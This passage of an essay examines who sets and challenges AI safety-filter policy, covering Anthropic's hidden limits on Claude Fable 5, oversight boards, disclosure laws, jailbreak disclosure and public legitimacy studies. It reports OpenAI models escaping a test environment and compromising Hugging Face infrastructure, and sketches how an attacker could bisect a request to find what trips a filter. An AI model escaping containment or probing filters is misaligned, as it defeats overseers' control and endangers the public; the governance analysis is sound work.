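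That tiny share of all requests could still be a large share of the requests from the organisations affected. If those organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic, the filter would have weakened up to 30% of their requests. A filter aimed at rivals would also have a small, concentrated effect, so the estimate is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives.

Anthropic's stated reason was safety. It worried about speeding up AI development in general, and especially about helping other developers build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it admitted it was uncertain how severe these risks were. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that the company had also supported having an option to slow AI development worldwide, but would not pause alone in case less cautious developers caught up.

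Critics saw the hidden limits as Anthropic's way of protecting its lead. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from Interconnects, a newsletter that favours open models, called them "market entrenchment tactics" and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it did for biology. Ball wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Goldman also noted that, just over a week before the release, Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public.

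Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, objected in a post quoted by Fortune that if the aim was to slow down frontier AI development, the leading company should stop using its best model for that work and let everyone else have it. Anthropic did not do this, and the same system card gives examples of its staff using Mythos 5 in AI research.

If Anthropic's defense is that it trusts its own safeguards more than other people's, which it could argue, one would expect an exemption for rivals with equally good safeguards, but the published description covers a type of work, whoever does it. One section of the revised card calls the limits "competitive use safeguards". That doesn't help the company's case, though it may only refer to the ban on building competing models in Anthropic's terms of service. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, is less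 critical. It argues that Anthropic had legitimate reasons, whether safety or competition, to keep rivals from using the model in this way, and that its serious mistake was to hide the limits.

Hiding them also made errors hard to detect. The research firm SemiAnalysis said Fable was degrading its work on running models efficiently on graphics chips, according to The Next Web (2026). That might have been a false positive, or the model might have been bad at the task, and users could not tell which. Anthropic announced its reversal the day after the release, and software developers who connect to Fable directly now get a reason for each block. Anthropic kept the restriction on frontier development, so the possible conflict of interest remains.

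### Has the AI industry captured US policy?

Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024. They spoke to people in government, universities and civil society, and contacted nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered. These came up most often:

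| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influence which problems policymakers work on | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby and take part in formal policymaking | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers and think tanks | 10 |
| Information management | Control what policymakers find out | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from policymakers' respect for the industry | 7 |
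| Media capture | Influence news coverage | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, although many were uneasy about its influence. These are the opinions of a small group, and the list of channels of influence may have reminded people of some they would not have brought up themselves. Agenda-setting, the top answer, is still interesting because it leaves little trace in the record of public comments. If companies persuade officials that AI safety means preventing biological weapons, a rule on fraud may never be proposed.

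More recently, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reached a stronger conclusion from different evidence in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, and they want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. But they say the study does not measure how far capture occurs. Their list also includes companies' violations of privacy and copyright law, which can be harmful but aren't evidence that the companies influenced those laws.

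### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Court review has less effect than its reputation suggests. Wagner found in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* that courts reviewed only 8% of the 90 air pollution rules, or about seven. The threat of a lawsuit may still make an agency more careful, but mostly towards groups that can afford to sue. Groups that did not send detailed comments generally lose the right to challenge the rule.

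Disclosure has better support, though it tends to expose problems without solving them. Anthropic's critics could object to the hidden limits only because the company had described them in its 319-page system card, and they got a reversal within about a day. For agencies, Murphy (2014) proposes prompt, searchable records of any contact that bears on a possible rule, even one not yet announced. Public interest groups could then see who was talking to officials while there was still time to respond, though Murphy accepts that the records would not give them the money to respond. The law did not require the EPA to record its early contacts, and outsiders could count them only because it did. They can't do the same for the federal framework on frontier models, which is unpublished.

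Groups with less money can gain influence by working together. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* cites a finding by the political scientist Maraam Dwidar that agencies respond more to comments from coalitions of different kinds of organisations. A joint comment from hospitals, penetration testers and a consumer group might therefore achieve more than three separate ones. It is hard to know how much of the effect comes from the mix of members and how much from mixed coalitions agreeing only on sensible requests.

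For standards bodies, *Allied Tube* is a strong argument for limiting each interest group's share of the final vote as well as its seats on the drafting panel. *Hydrolevel* suggests that people should not interpret a standard when their employer stands to gain from the answer. Neither case tests how well such rules work, and companies can get around a limit if the committee defines the groups badly. For example, an AI developer and a cloud company that has invested billions in it could count as separate interests.

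Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, and research funding from outside the industry. Nobody has shown that this would prevent capture in AI, but some indirect evidence suggests it would help. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. AI companies can currently supply far more of both than anyone else. An independent laboratory that measured and published the miss rates and false positive rates of each company's filters would give other commenters comparable data to submit.

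## Who can challenge a bad filter policy?

Whoever writes a filter policy will get parts of it wrong. Suppose a biologist at a small university is developing a vaccine, and the filter keeps sending her questions about growing a weakened virus to a weaker model. Suppose also that the filter lets an attacker use a frontier model to write some of the code for a ransomware attack, and the attack causes a hospital to cancel a patient's operation. The biologist is a customer and sees each time the filter reroutes a question, but the patient may never have used the model and will probably never learn that it was involved.

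| | Company policy | Consensus standard | US agency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can they read the rule? | In part | Yes, but often for a fee | Yes, free of charge |
| Do they learn that a filter applied it? | The biologist usually does, the patient doesn't | The same | The same, unless the rule requires notice |
| Do they get reasons? | At most, the category of the block | For the wording, if they objected to a draft | For the wording, in the published explanation |
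| Can they appeal to someone independent? | Only to a court | To an appeals panel, mostly about procedure | To a court, if they can show that the rule harms them |
| What can they win? | An exemption for the biologist, possibly damages for the patient | A revised standard, very rarely damages | A revised rule, but no damages |

A company runs the filter no matter who writes the policy, so a standard or regulation that only set error rates would not help the biologist find out why her request failed. It would also have to require the company to tell users about each block and give a reason.

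### Complaining to the company

The biologist can apply for Anthropic's exemption for life scientists, but if the company turns her down, she can do little except ask again. Claude's constitution gives users no appeals or remedies, as Nossel points out in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*. Nossel wants users to have notice, explanations and a way to contest "unexplained refusals".

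Developers' contracts often limit what a customer can recover. OpenAI's consumer terms in 2025, for example, required arbitration for most US disputes and capped damages at $100 or a year's payments, whichever was higher.

Social media users in the EU have more rights. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post has to give reasons and handle a complaint. The user can then go to an independent dispute body, though its decisions don't bind the platform. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content. People mostly appeal when they think they have a good case, so this isn't the platforms' overall error rate. The biologist probably can't use this route, because a chatbot's private answer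 is not a post on a platform.

### Suing for damages

The patient never agreed to the developer's terms, so the cap on damages doesn't apply. But the patient would have to find out which model the attacker used, and the evidence is in the developer's logs, if the developer still has them. The patient would also have to show that the filter was unreasonably weak and that its weakness caused the harm. The developer would reply that a criminal chose to attack the hospital and could have got the same code elsewhere.

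Families suing over chatbot conversations can build a case more easily at the start because they can often read the conversations. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son died by suicide. They alleged that the company's moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody had stopped the conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued in part that the boy had broken its terms of use. If the allegation is right, the classifier worked, and the fault was in the policy on what should happen after a message is flagged.

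The EU's new Product Liability Directive will give claimants some help with evidence. It treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The directive covers injury and property damage, so it could help the patient but not the biologist, who has lost only time.

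Lawsuits can also discourage companies from looking for problems. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) suggests that some developers may ignore reports of jailbreaks because a written record could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. This is a reason to make companies acknowledge such reports, since they could otherwise benefit from not knowing about their filters' failures.

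### What disclosure laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish the model's intended uses, general restrictions on its use, a way to contact the company and a summary of the risk assessment. A developer could probably comply by saying it restricts dangerous biology requests. It doesn't have to publish the filter's rules, its miss rate or how many harmless requests it blocks.

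The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers expert-level help with biological weapons, but cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The attack on the patient's hospital would not qualify, because a person directed it.

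Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but they have to explain each redaction in general terms and keep the full text for five years. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Members of the public can report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, but a jailbreak that has hurt nobody would rarely count as one.

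Company insiders can do more. SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. This could protect an engineer who reported that a biology filter missed far more than the company had claimed, but not a colleague who reported that it blocked too many vaccine researchers, because a false positive isn't a catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows the Californian law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. Neither law lets the biologist or the patient sue under it.

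The EU's AI Act gives officials more information. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. They must also keep technical documentation, including their acceptable use policies, and give it to the office on request. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a case from July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the AI company Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI told both the AI Office and the public. But the Act doesn't require developers to publish their filter rules or give users reasons for a block. Businesses that build products on a model can file a complaint with the AI Office about the model's developer, so the biologist's software supplier may have a better way to complain than she does.

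### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which has issued decisions since January 2021, is the best-documented outside check on a company's content rules. It has about 20 members from around the world, including academics, lawyers and former politicians. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the Board to review Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up. The Board compares that decision with Meta's published rules and with international human rights law, so it can also find fault with the rules themselves.

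Meta has agreed to obey its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts and to respond to the Board's broader recommendations within 60 days. No law requires this, and Douek (2024) observes in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* that the rulings have force only as long as Meta accepts them. Meta pays for the Board through a trust and can't take back money it has already committed. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*, Carozza announced that the funding now runs through 2028.

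The Board can help people harmed by a post as well as people whose posts Meta removed, but it can't award compensation. In September 2026 it ordered Facebook to remove deepfakes of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner, and it made nine recommendations (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). In its summary of the councillor's case, the Board gives hate speech against refugees as the reason for removal, not the harm to the councillor (Oversight Board, 2026, *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*).

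#### Caseload and results

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions, or one decision for about every 8,600 appeals. Of the 65, 31 were summary decisions, which normally cover cases where Meta admits its mistake after the Board asks about a post. In 2021 the Board overturned Meta in 14 of 20 cases. These figures are a poor measure of how often Meta is wrong, because the Board chooses difficult or important cases.

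The Board's claims about its recommendations need a closer look. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* says that Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. The annual report gives almost the same figure, 74%, but its breakdown is less flattering:

| What happened to the recommendation | Number |
|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out in full | 60 |
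| Published information shows that Meta carried it out in part | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done it, or already did it, but has published no proof | 47 |
| Meta declined, omitted or reframed it | 72 |

Published evidence shows that Meta has fully or partly implemented 107 of the 317 recommendations, or 34%. That is still a lot of influence for a body that can't force Meta to adopt any of them.

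In 2021 the Board criticised Meta's automated systems, which closely resemble safety filters, for removing posts that raised awareness of breast cancer. Following the Board's recommendation, Meta deployed a new classifier, and over 28 days in 2023 it sent an extra 1,000 such posts to human reviewers instead of removing them. Another recommendation led Meta to relax its rule on the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", which had caused more removals than any other word. The number of widely viewed posts containing the word then rose by 19.5%. That suggests people could speak more freely, but the Board doesn't report how many of the extra posts were harmful.

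Douek accepts that Meta's Oversight Board is independent and has won real reforms, but thinks it avoids the hardest questions, which it was created to address. The Board also can't stop Meta from changing its policies. In January 2025 Meta ended fact-checking in the United States and loosened its hate speech rules, and the Board complained afterwards that the company had announced the changes hastily.

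### Should AI companies copy the Board?

Oversight Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, want AI companies to set up bodies with irrevocable funding and members whom the company can't easily remove. These bodies would publish their reasons and could make some binding decisions. The Board itself publicly appealed to developers in October 2026 in *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right*.

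Their best argument is that a company has to explain itself when an informed outsider can question it in public. The Board's binding rulings are harder to apply to filters. When the Board overturns a removal, Meta restores the post, but a blocked request leaves no answer to restore. An order to allow "this kind of request" would also change the filter for everyone, including attackers who used the same words. The patient has the opposite problem, because nobody can take back code an attacker already has.

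Speed is another difficulty. The Board's original rules allowed 90 days for an ordinary case, and Anthropic has released a new version of Fable about every 11 weeks. A ruling might arrive after a newer version had replaced the model it concerned.

Yoshino concedes in *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026) that the board's recommendations have had more impact than its binding rulings, many of which corrected obvious mistakes. An AI company could therefore get much of the benefit from a board that only gave advice, as long as the company had to reply in public. Binding decisions would work better for exemptions. If a panel with biosafety experts decided that Anthropic had wrongly rejected the biologist's application, one laboratory would get access and the filter would stay the same for everyone else.

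Companies have little incentive to set up such a panel. Kate Klonick, who has studied the Board since its creation, says other platforms considered a similar body but decided their reputations weren't bad enough to need one. Yoshino fears that AI companies will also wait for a crisis. They can't simply hire the existing Board either. GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* relays a report that Meta has so far declined to move forward with the Board's plan to work for other companies.

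#### A court inside the company

Darmon and Reed (2026), in *Courts for AI Constitutions*, think the Board largely failed because its rulings covered only near-identical posts and its members worked part-time. They propose that each AI developer set up an internal court of perhaps five to seven full-time staff. Users would press a button to flag a refusal or a bad answer, and AI would sort the flags and pick out cases that raised a new question. The court would choose which of these to hear, invite written arguments from the public and publish its reasons. The company would then train its models on the rulings, so one decision could affect millions of conversations.

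This solves much of the problem of scale. It would suit a filter that reads a written policy, because the company could add the rulings to the text, but it would help less with setting a trained classifier's threshold. Its main weakness is that the judges would work for the company whose policy they were reviewing. Darmon and Reed argue that outsiders lack the technical knowledge and can't retrain the model, but are open to adding outside members later. However, a company could keep the retraining in-house and still let outsiders decide the cases.

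### Appealing against a standard

If a standards body had written the policy under ANSI's rules, the biologist could appeal to that body and then to ANSI. Because these appeals are mainly about procedure, an overcautious rule adopted through a fair process would stand. In ISO and IEC, she would have to persuade a national standards body to appeal for her.

The patient would probably hear of the standard only after the attack. Courts have occasionally made a private standard-setter pay damages for a weak standard. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's highest court upheld a negligence verdict against an association that had not recommended an available screening test for donated blood. William Snyder had contracted HIV from a transfusion in 1984, and the jury held the association 30% responsible. Other courts have refused to hold associations liable, partly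 because the associations don't control the companies that follow their advice.

#### Free access to standards

It is hard for people to challenge a standard they can't afford to read. Standards bodies say they need sales income to pay for their work. Public.Resource.Org, a small American non-profit, has fought them on two continents, arguing that everyone should be able to read the law for free.

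In the United States, ASTM and two other standards organisations sued a volunteer organisation in 2013 for posting their standards online. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that non-commercial posting of standards that had become law was fair use, an exception to copyright. The standards served a different purpose once they were law, and the standards organisations had not shown that free copies significantly hurt their sales. But the court didn't cancel the copyright or require anyone to provide free copies, so public access still depended on the volunteer organisation, which had spent ten years in court.

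The EU case began in 2018, when Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest required the Commission to release the four standards. The court did not decide the copyright question.

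Both rulings depend on the standard having legal force. If insurers and large customers, rather than the law, required AI companies to follow a filter standard, the biologist might still have to buy a copy to find out why the model wouldn't answer her.

### Taking an agency to court

Anyone could read a federal rule and the agency's published reasons for it. But a challenger needs standing, which means showing that the rule caused a real injury and that a court could remedy it. The biologist might not be able to show that a court could help her. Anthropic chose to restrict biology before any agency told it to, so the agency could argue that her requests would still be blocked if the court struck down the rule. The patient can point to a real injury, but would have to show that a stricter rule was likely to prevent another one.

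Organisations therefore bring many of these cases. Insurance companies, not injured motorists, won the 1983 case about airbags. In 1993, the advocacy group Public Citizen and a trade union asked OSHA for a stricter limit on hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer. A federal appeals court ordered the agency to act in 2002 because of the long delay, and OSHA issued the standard in 2006. The court's order corrected a serious failure, but workers waited 13 years from the first request.

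Litigation is expensive even for the winner. Suppose a challenge takes 600 hours of lawyers' time at $500 an hour, or $300,000. The Equal Access to Justice Act lets some people and small organisations recover legal fees if the government's position was not substantially justified, but normally at about $250 an hour. At that rate, the winner would still have to pay $150,000.

A successful challenger usually gets the rule struck down or sent back to the agency, not compensation. The patient could not normally sue the government for damages either, because federal law protects officials' policy choices, even careless ones. Since *Corner Post v. Federal Reserve* (2024), the usual six-year time limit starts when a rule first injures the challenger. A laboratory that opens ten years after the rule can therefore still sue, unless the statute sets a different deadline.

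### Openness and secrecy

People can't contest a rule without knowing roughly what it is, but a detailed explanation may help an attacker, depending on what the company reveals. Suppose a request has 16 sentences and one of them triggers the filter. An attacker who learns only that the request failed can find that sentence in four tries by repeatedly testing half of the remaining candidates. If the company reveals which sentence triggered the filter, the attacker saves those four tries, and a biologist whose request was blocked can tell immediately whether the filter made a mistake.

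Real filters judge a whole conversation, so finding what triggered a block may take longer. But hiding the reasons for blocks gives little protection unless the company also stops people from probing the filter repeatedly. The general categories and the reason for each block therefore seem fairly safe to publish. Lists of the critical steps in making a pathogen, the test questions and working jailbreaks are much more dangerous to publish. A company could show those to an independent reviewer bound by confidentiality, so that someone outside the company could still check a disputed block.

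Secrecy also affects the researchers who find false negatives. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's reward programmes for biological and chemical jailbreaks require confidentiality agreements, which can cover a flaw even after the company has fixed it. The companies also grade findings against criteria that researchers can't see. But for cybersecurity, Anthropic lets anyone report a jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing such an agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with the company, and tell other developers. When Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence in October 2025 that its model would give step-by-step help with a chemical weapon, he got only an automated reply.

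They propose publishing the grading criteria, letting researchers appeal to an independent expert, and publicly reporting how often a company's leaders overrule that expert. They also want a clearing house that would tell every affected developer about a jailbreak, give them time to fix it and then let the researcher publish. Software security has had a body like this since 1988. The clearing house would protect people like the patient, who can't test a filter themselves, but it wouldn't compensate them.

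### Collective challenges

In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue that public consultations are not enough, because the company chooses the questions and can ignore the answers. They want people to be able to challenge decisions after the company has made them. To do so, people need ways to organise, reviewers who are separate from the decision-makers, and information that doesn't come from the company.

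Organising would help the biologist most. One blocked request looks like bad luck, but a professional society that collected 500 of them from its members could show which legitimate techniques the filter kept blocking. Hospitals and their insurers could do something similar for patients by pooling evidence of attacks that involved AI.

Outsiders can already gather information about filters by sending models test requests. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (July 2026) examined whether models refuse to write material such as flyers and poems criticising governments. EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions* (2026) reports that ten commercial models refused 34% of politically critical requests about countries that restrict speech, and 14% of those about countries that protect it better. These refusals can come from a model's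 training as well as from a separate filter, but the study gave critics a figure that no company had supplied.

Capability gates are harder to test from outside. Researchers who ask for help with a pathogen to test the filter may break the developer's usage policy and lose their accounts. To measure biology filters independently, approved testers would need a promise from developers, or a law, that protects them when they act in good faith.

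## Whose rules does the public accept as legitimate?

People tolerate rules they dislike more readily if they accept that whoever made them had the right to. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) mentions the US Supreme Court, which settled the disputed 2000 presidential election without measurable loss of standing. Similarly, if a filter keeps blocking a biologist's vaccine questions, she might apply for an exemption instead of looking for a jailbreak if she respects whoever wrote the policy.

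Researchers can measure whether the public accepts a rule-maker's authority, which they call perceived legitimacy. This is separate from whether the rule-maker actually has the right to set the rules. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) blurs the two by defining legitimacy as recognition, the audience's judgement that someone is using power rightfully. On that definition, a company could become legitimate through good advertising. The article's recommendations are more demanding than its definition. It recommends that the public write and own the rules that govern AI, and that people get reasons for decisions and a "credible second look" at them.

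### Three grounds for a right to make rules

The political scientists Fritz Scharpf and Vivien Schmidt distinguish legitimacy that comes from who took part, from a fair procedure, and from good results.

An agency gives the public the most opportunity to participate, at least in a democracy. Voters elect the legislature that gives the agency its powers, and anyone can comment on a draft, although businesses do this far more effectively than anyone else. A standards committee admits people with a direct interest, but most of the public has never heard of it. Outsiders have no right to take part when a company writes its own policy.

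Agencies and standards bodies do well on procedure because they have to publish drafts, respond to objections and face appeals. A company can do the same voluntarily, but it can also stop doing so.

Good results are the best argument for company authorship. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if people do better by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. On this view, a developer that stopped more attacks than any agency could, with fewer wrongful blocks, would have a reasonable claim to write the rules. The philosopher David Estlund replies to experts who claim authority: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know best what her neighbours should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to control their diets.

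Results also can't settle a dispute about what a good result is, so this argument is stronger for ransomware than for election falsehoods.

Public trust can't replace these grounds. Customers may trust a company because its product works well for them, without having read its filter policy.

### Experts, juries and agreeing with the outcome

Pan and colleagues tested whether who makes a moderation decision affects how legitimate people think it is. They recruited US Facebook users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and analysed 93 responses. Each participant saw four posts from a set of nine contentious ones about violence, hate speech and misinformation. Each post came with a randomly chosen decision to remove it or leave it up. The researchers attributed one decision each to a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel and a "digital jury" of Facebook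 users.

Participants rated each process on five statements, such as whether they could trust it, using a five-point scale, so totals could vary by 20 points. The expert panel scored 1.7 points higher than the jury, which the researchers had expected to do best, and 1.8 points higher than the algorithm. The panel's one-point lead over the contractors could have been due to chance.

Agreement with the decision mattered much more. Moving from one end of the five-point agreement scale to the other changed the rating by about 7.4 points, and each step changed it about as much as replacing the algorithm with experts did. Agreement alone explained 27% of the variation in ratings.

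One of the five statements was about participants' satisfaction with how the process had handled the decision, so the measure partly reflects agreement with the decision itself. However, Pan and colleagues got consistent results when they analysed the statements separately. A bigger limitation is that participants read only a brief description of each process. People might accept an unpopular ruling more readily from a court that has earned public goodwill over decades than from a jury they have just heard of.

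In their explanations, many participants valued training and group decisions, and 42% suggested that groups are more trustworthy or impartial than one moderator. Few mentioned independence from Facebook. About half chose the algorithm as the most impartial process, but a third chose it as the least trustworthy.

The researchers recommend that an independent expert panel draft moderation guidelines. This is sensible, but their experiment tested rulings on individual posts, and they deliberately left out policy writing.

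If people judge filters in the same way, a wide safety margin will make its author less popular, because users notice wrongful blocks but not the attacks that didn't happen. A company or agency could improve its ratings by narrowing the margin, which is a good reason not to let users' approval decide whether a capability gate is legitimate.

### Governments or technology firms?

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a much larger experiment that dealt directly with AI rules. They surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025, first asking them to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed "that AI requires regulation". The average was above the midpoint in every country, highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, and lowest in South Africa and India.

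Participants then chose between two imaginary proposals at a time. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to estimate how much each one affected participants' choices.

Safety had the largest effect. People chose proposals that prioritised it about 56% of the time, compared with 44% for those that prioritised innovation. The gap between governments and firms was only about a quarter as large, or three percentage points, and it varied between countries:

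| Country | Preferred authority | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Technology firms, slightly | International |
| China | Government | National |
| Germany | Government | International |
| India | No significant preference | International |
| South Africa | No significant preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Government | International |
| United States | Government | No clear preference |

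Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that US policy, with its emphasis on innovation and markets, does not match what Americans want. That conclusion is fair on safety, but the three-point preference on who should govern is weak. If the effects simply add together, a proposal for firms to put safety first would easily beat one for governments to put innovation first. As in the Facebook experiment, people seem to have cared more about what a decision did than about who made it.

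People can also want AI regulated without trusting whoever writes the rules. Neither trust in government nor trust in technology firms predicted whether participants wanted regulation, but participants who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to want it.

The proposals in the experiment concerned AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, so the results are an imperfect guide to opinions on filters. Participants preferred government authority in policing and warfare but had no clear preference in the workplace. They might therefore want officials to write capability gates and care less who writes a chatbot's rules on rude language, but the experiment didn't test this. It also offered only governments and firms as options, so it can't show how people would feel about a standards body. In China, some participants may have been reluctant to tell a survey company that they wanted less government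 control.

### When companies ask the public

Two AI companies have tried to make their rules more legitimate by asking people what the rules should be. Both exercises concerned the broader documents that describe how a model should behave, not safety filters.

#### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, except that it left out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and those they considered irrelevant, which left 275.

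Software then sorted the participants into two groups, each made up of people with similar opinions. Each statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the estimated share of the other. Suppose the larger group makes up 65% of participants. If 98% of that group and 60% of the smaller one agree with a statement, its overall support is about 85%, but its score is 0.59 (0.98 × 0.60), below the cut-off of about 0.72.

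*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring is stricter than a simple majority, since a statement needs at least 72% support in each group. But this threshold protects only the two groups the software identified. Vaccine researchers scattered across both would have no protection against a popular rule that stopped their work. The method also discards statements on which the groups strongly disagree, though those disagreements are what a content gate's policy most needs to settle.

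Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the public's 95 most widely supported ideas, partly to make the two documents easier to compare.

Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and maths. It tended to reframe contentious topics positively instead of refusing to discuss them. Anthropic did not adopt the public constitution for Claude, but in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

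#### OpenAI's Model Spec

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries about particular answers instead of general rules. Roughly a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where values differ. An AI model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

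That figure may overstate how closely the Model Spec matches the participants' views. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it read the Spec. The model might therefore have agreed with the participants even where the Spec was vague.

Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned some of these disagreements into proposed amendments. Its internal reviewers adopted some of the amendments, put off others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. OpenAI was less willing to change the highest-ranking rules in its Model Spec.

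The reviewers had some good reasons for caution. Someone who judges a single persuasive political message has no reason to think about what would happen if a campaign sent a million of them. But OpenAI alone decided how much weight that risk deserved. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant, and it admitted that such a heavily automated process might not provide enough legitimacy.

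OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions separate pilot studies with about 1,000 people, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* reports that the company continues to invest in public feedback.

#### What these exercises leave out

Cohen and Suzor's objection to company-run consultations applies to both exercises. They cite interviews with AI practitioners suggesting that companies would rather run quick consultations on narrow questions than involve the public when they first decide what problem to work on. They also warn that a majority may overlook a threat that falls on a small group, even when it concerns an interest everyone shares. For example, few people would notice a filter that obstructed vaccine research, even though everyone benefits from vaccines.

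A public exercise could be useful for capability gates, even though most people can't say which step in making a pathogen is critical. Setting a filter's threshold means deciding how many wrongly blocked questions to accept to prevent one attack, and the public can make that value judgement. Neither exercise appears to have asked them about this tradeoff.

### A human-rights test

A policy can be popular and still violate people's rights. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information. A government may restrict that freedom only if it meets three conditions:

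- Legality: the rule is public and clear enough for people to know what it forbids.
- Legitimate aim: the rule protects other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, or public health or morals.
- Necessity: the restriction is the least intrusive one that works, and is proportionate to the aim.

The treaty doesn't bind companies, but under UN principles on business they should avoid infringing human rights. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) use the treaty to judge AI companies' rules, but accept that its application to chatbots is uncertain. For example, under UN guidance, one factor in whether hate speech is criminal is how widely it spreads, and only the user sees a chatbot's answer unless they share it.

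The test is hard to meet for rules on disinformation, because the treaty also protects many false statements. The UN Human Rights Committee has ruled out general bans on mistaken opinions or incorrect interpretations of past events. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues think a chatbot can reasonably give the most reliable information available when someone asks whether Covid leaked from a laboratory. If the chatbot refuses to write a social media post arguing that Covid did leak, the company should be able to justify the refusal under the three conditions.

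#### Eight providers' rules

In *Position*, a paper on AI usage policies and human rights law, Calvet-Bademunt turns these conditions into criteria that developers can check when drafting a disinformation rule. The paper applies them to the public policies of eight leading providers as of 21 January 2026 and finds recurring problems with all three conditions. Bans were vague, providers did not properly explain the harm they were trying to prevent, and they said little about why milder measures would not be enough.

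A ban on "misleading election content" would have all of these faults. A better rule might forbid false statements about when, where or how to vote, state that its aim is to protect voting rights, and have the model correct an error before it refuses a request.

An earlier comparison gives results for each provider, but for hate speech. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues examined policies they had collected in May and June 2025:

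| Provider | Defines the protected groups | Gives some detail on the kinds of speech banned | Has shown publicly that it considers milder measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | No | No | No |
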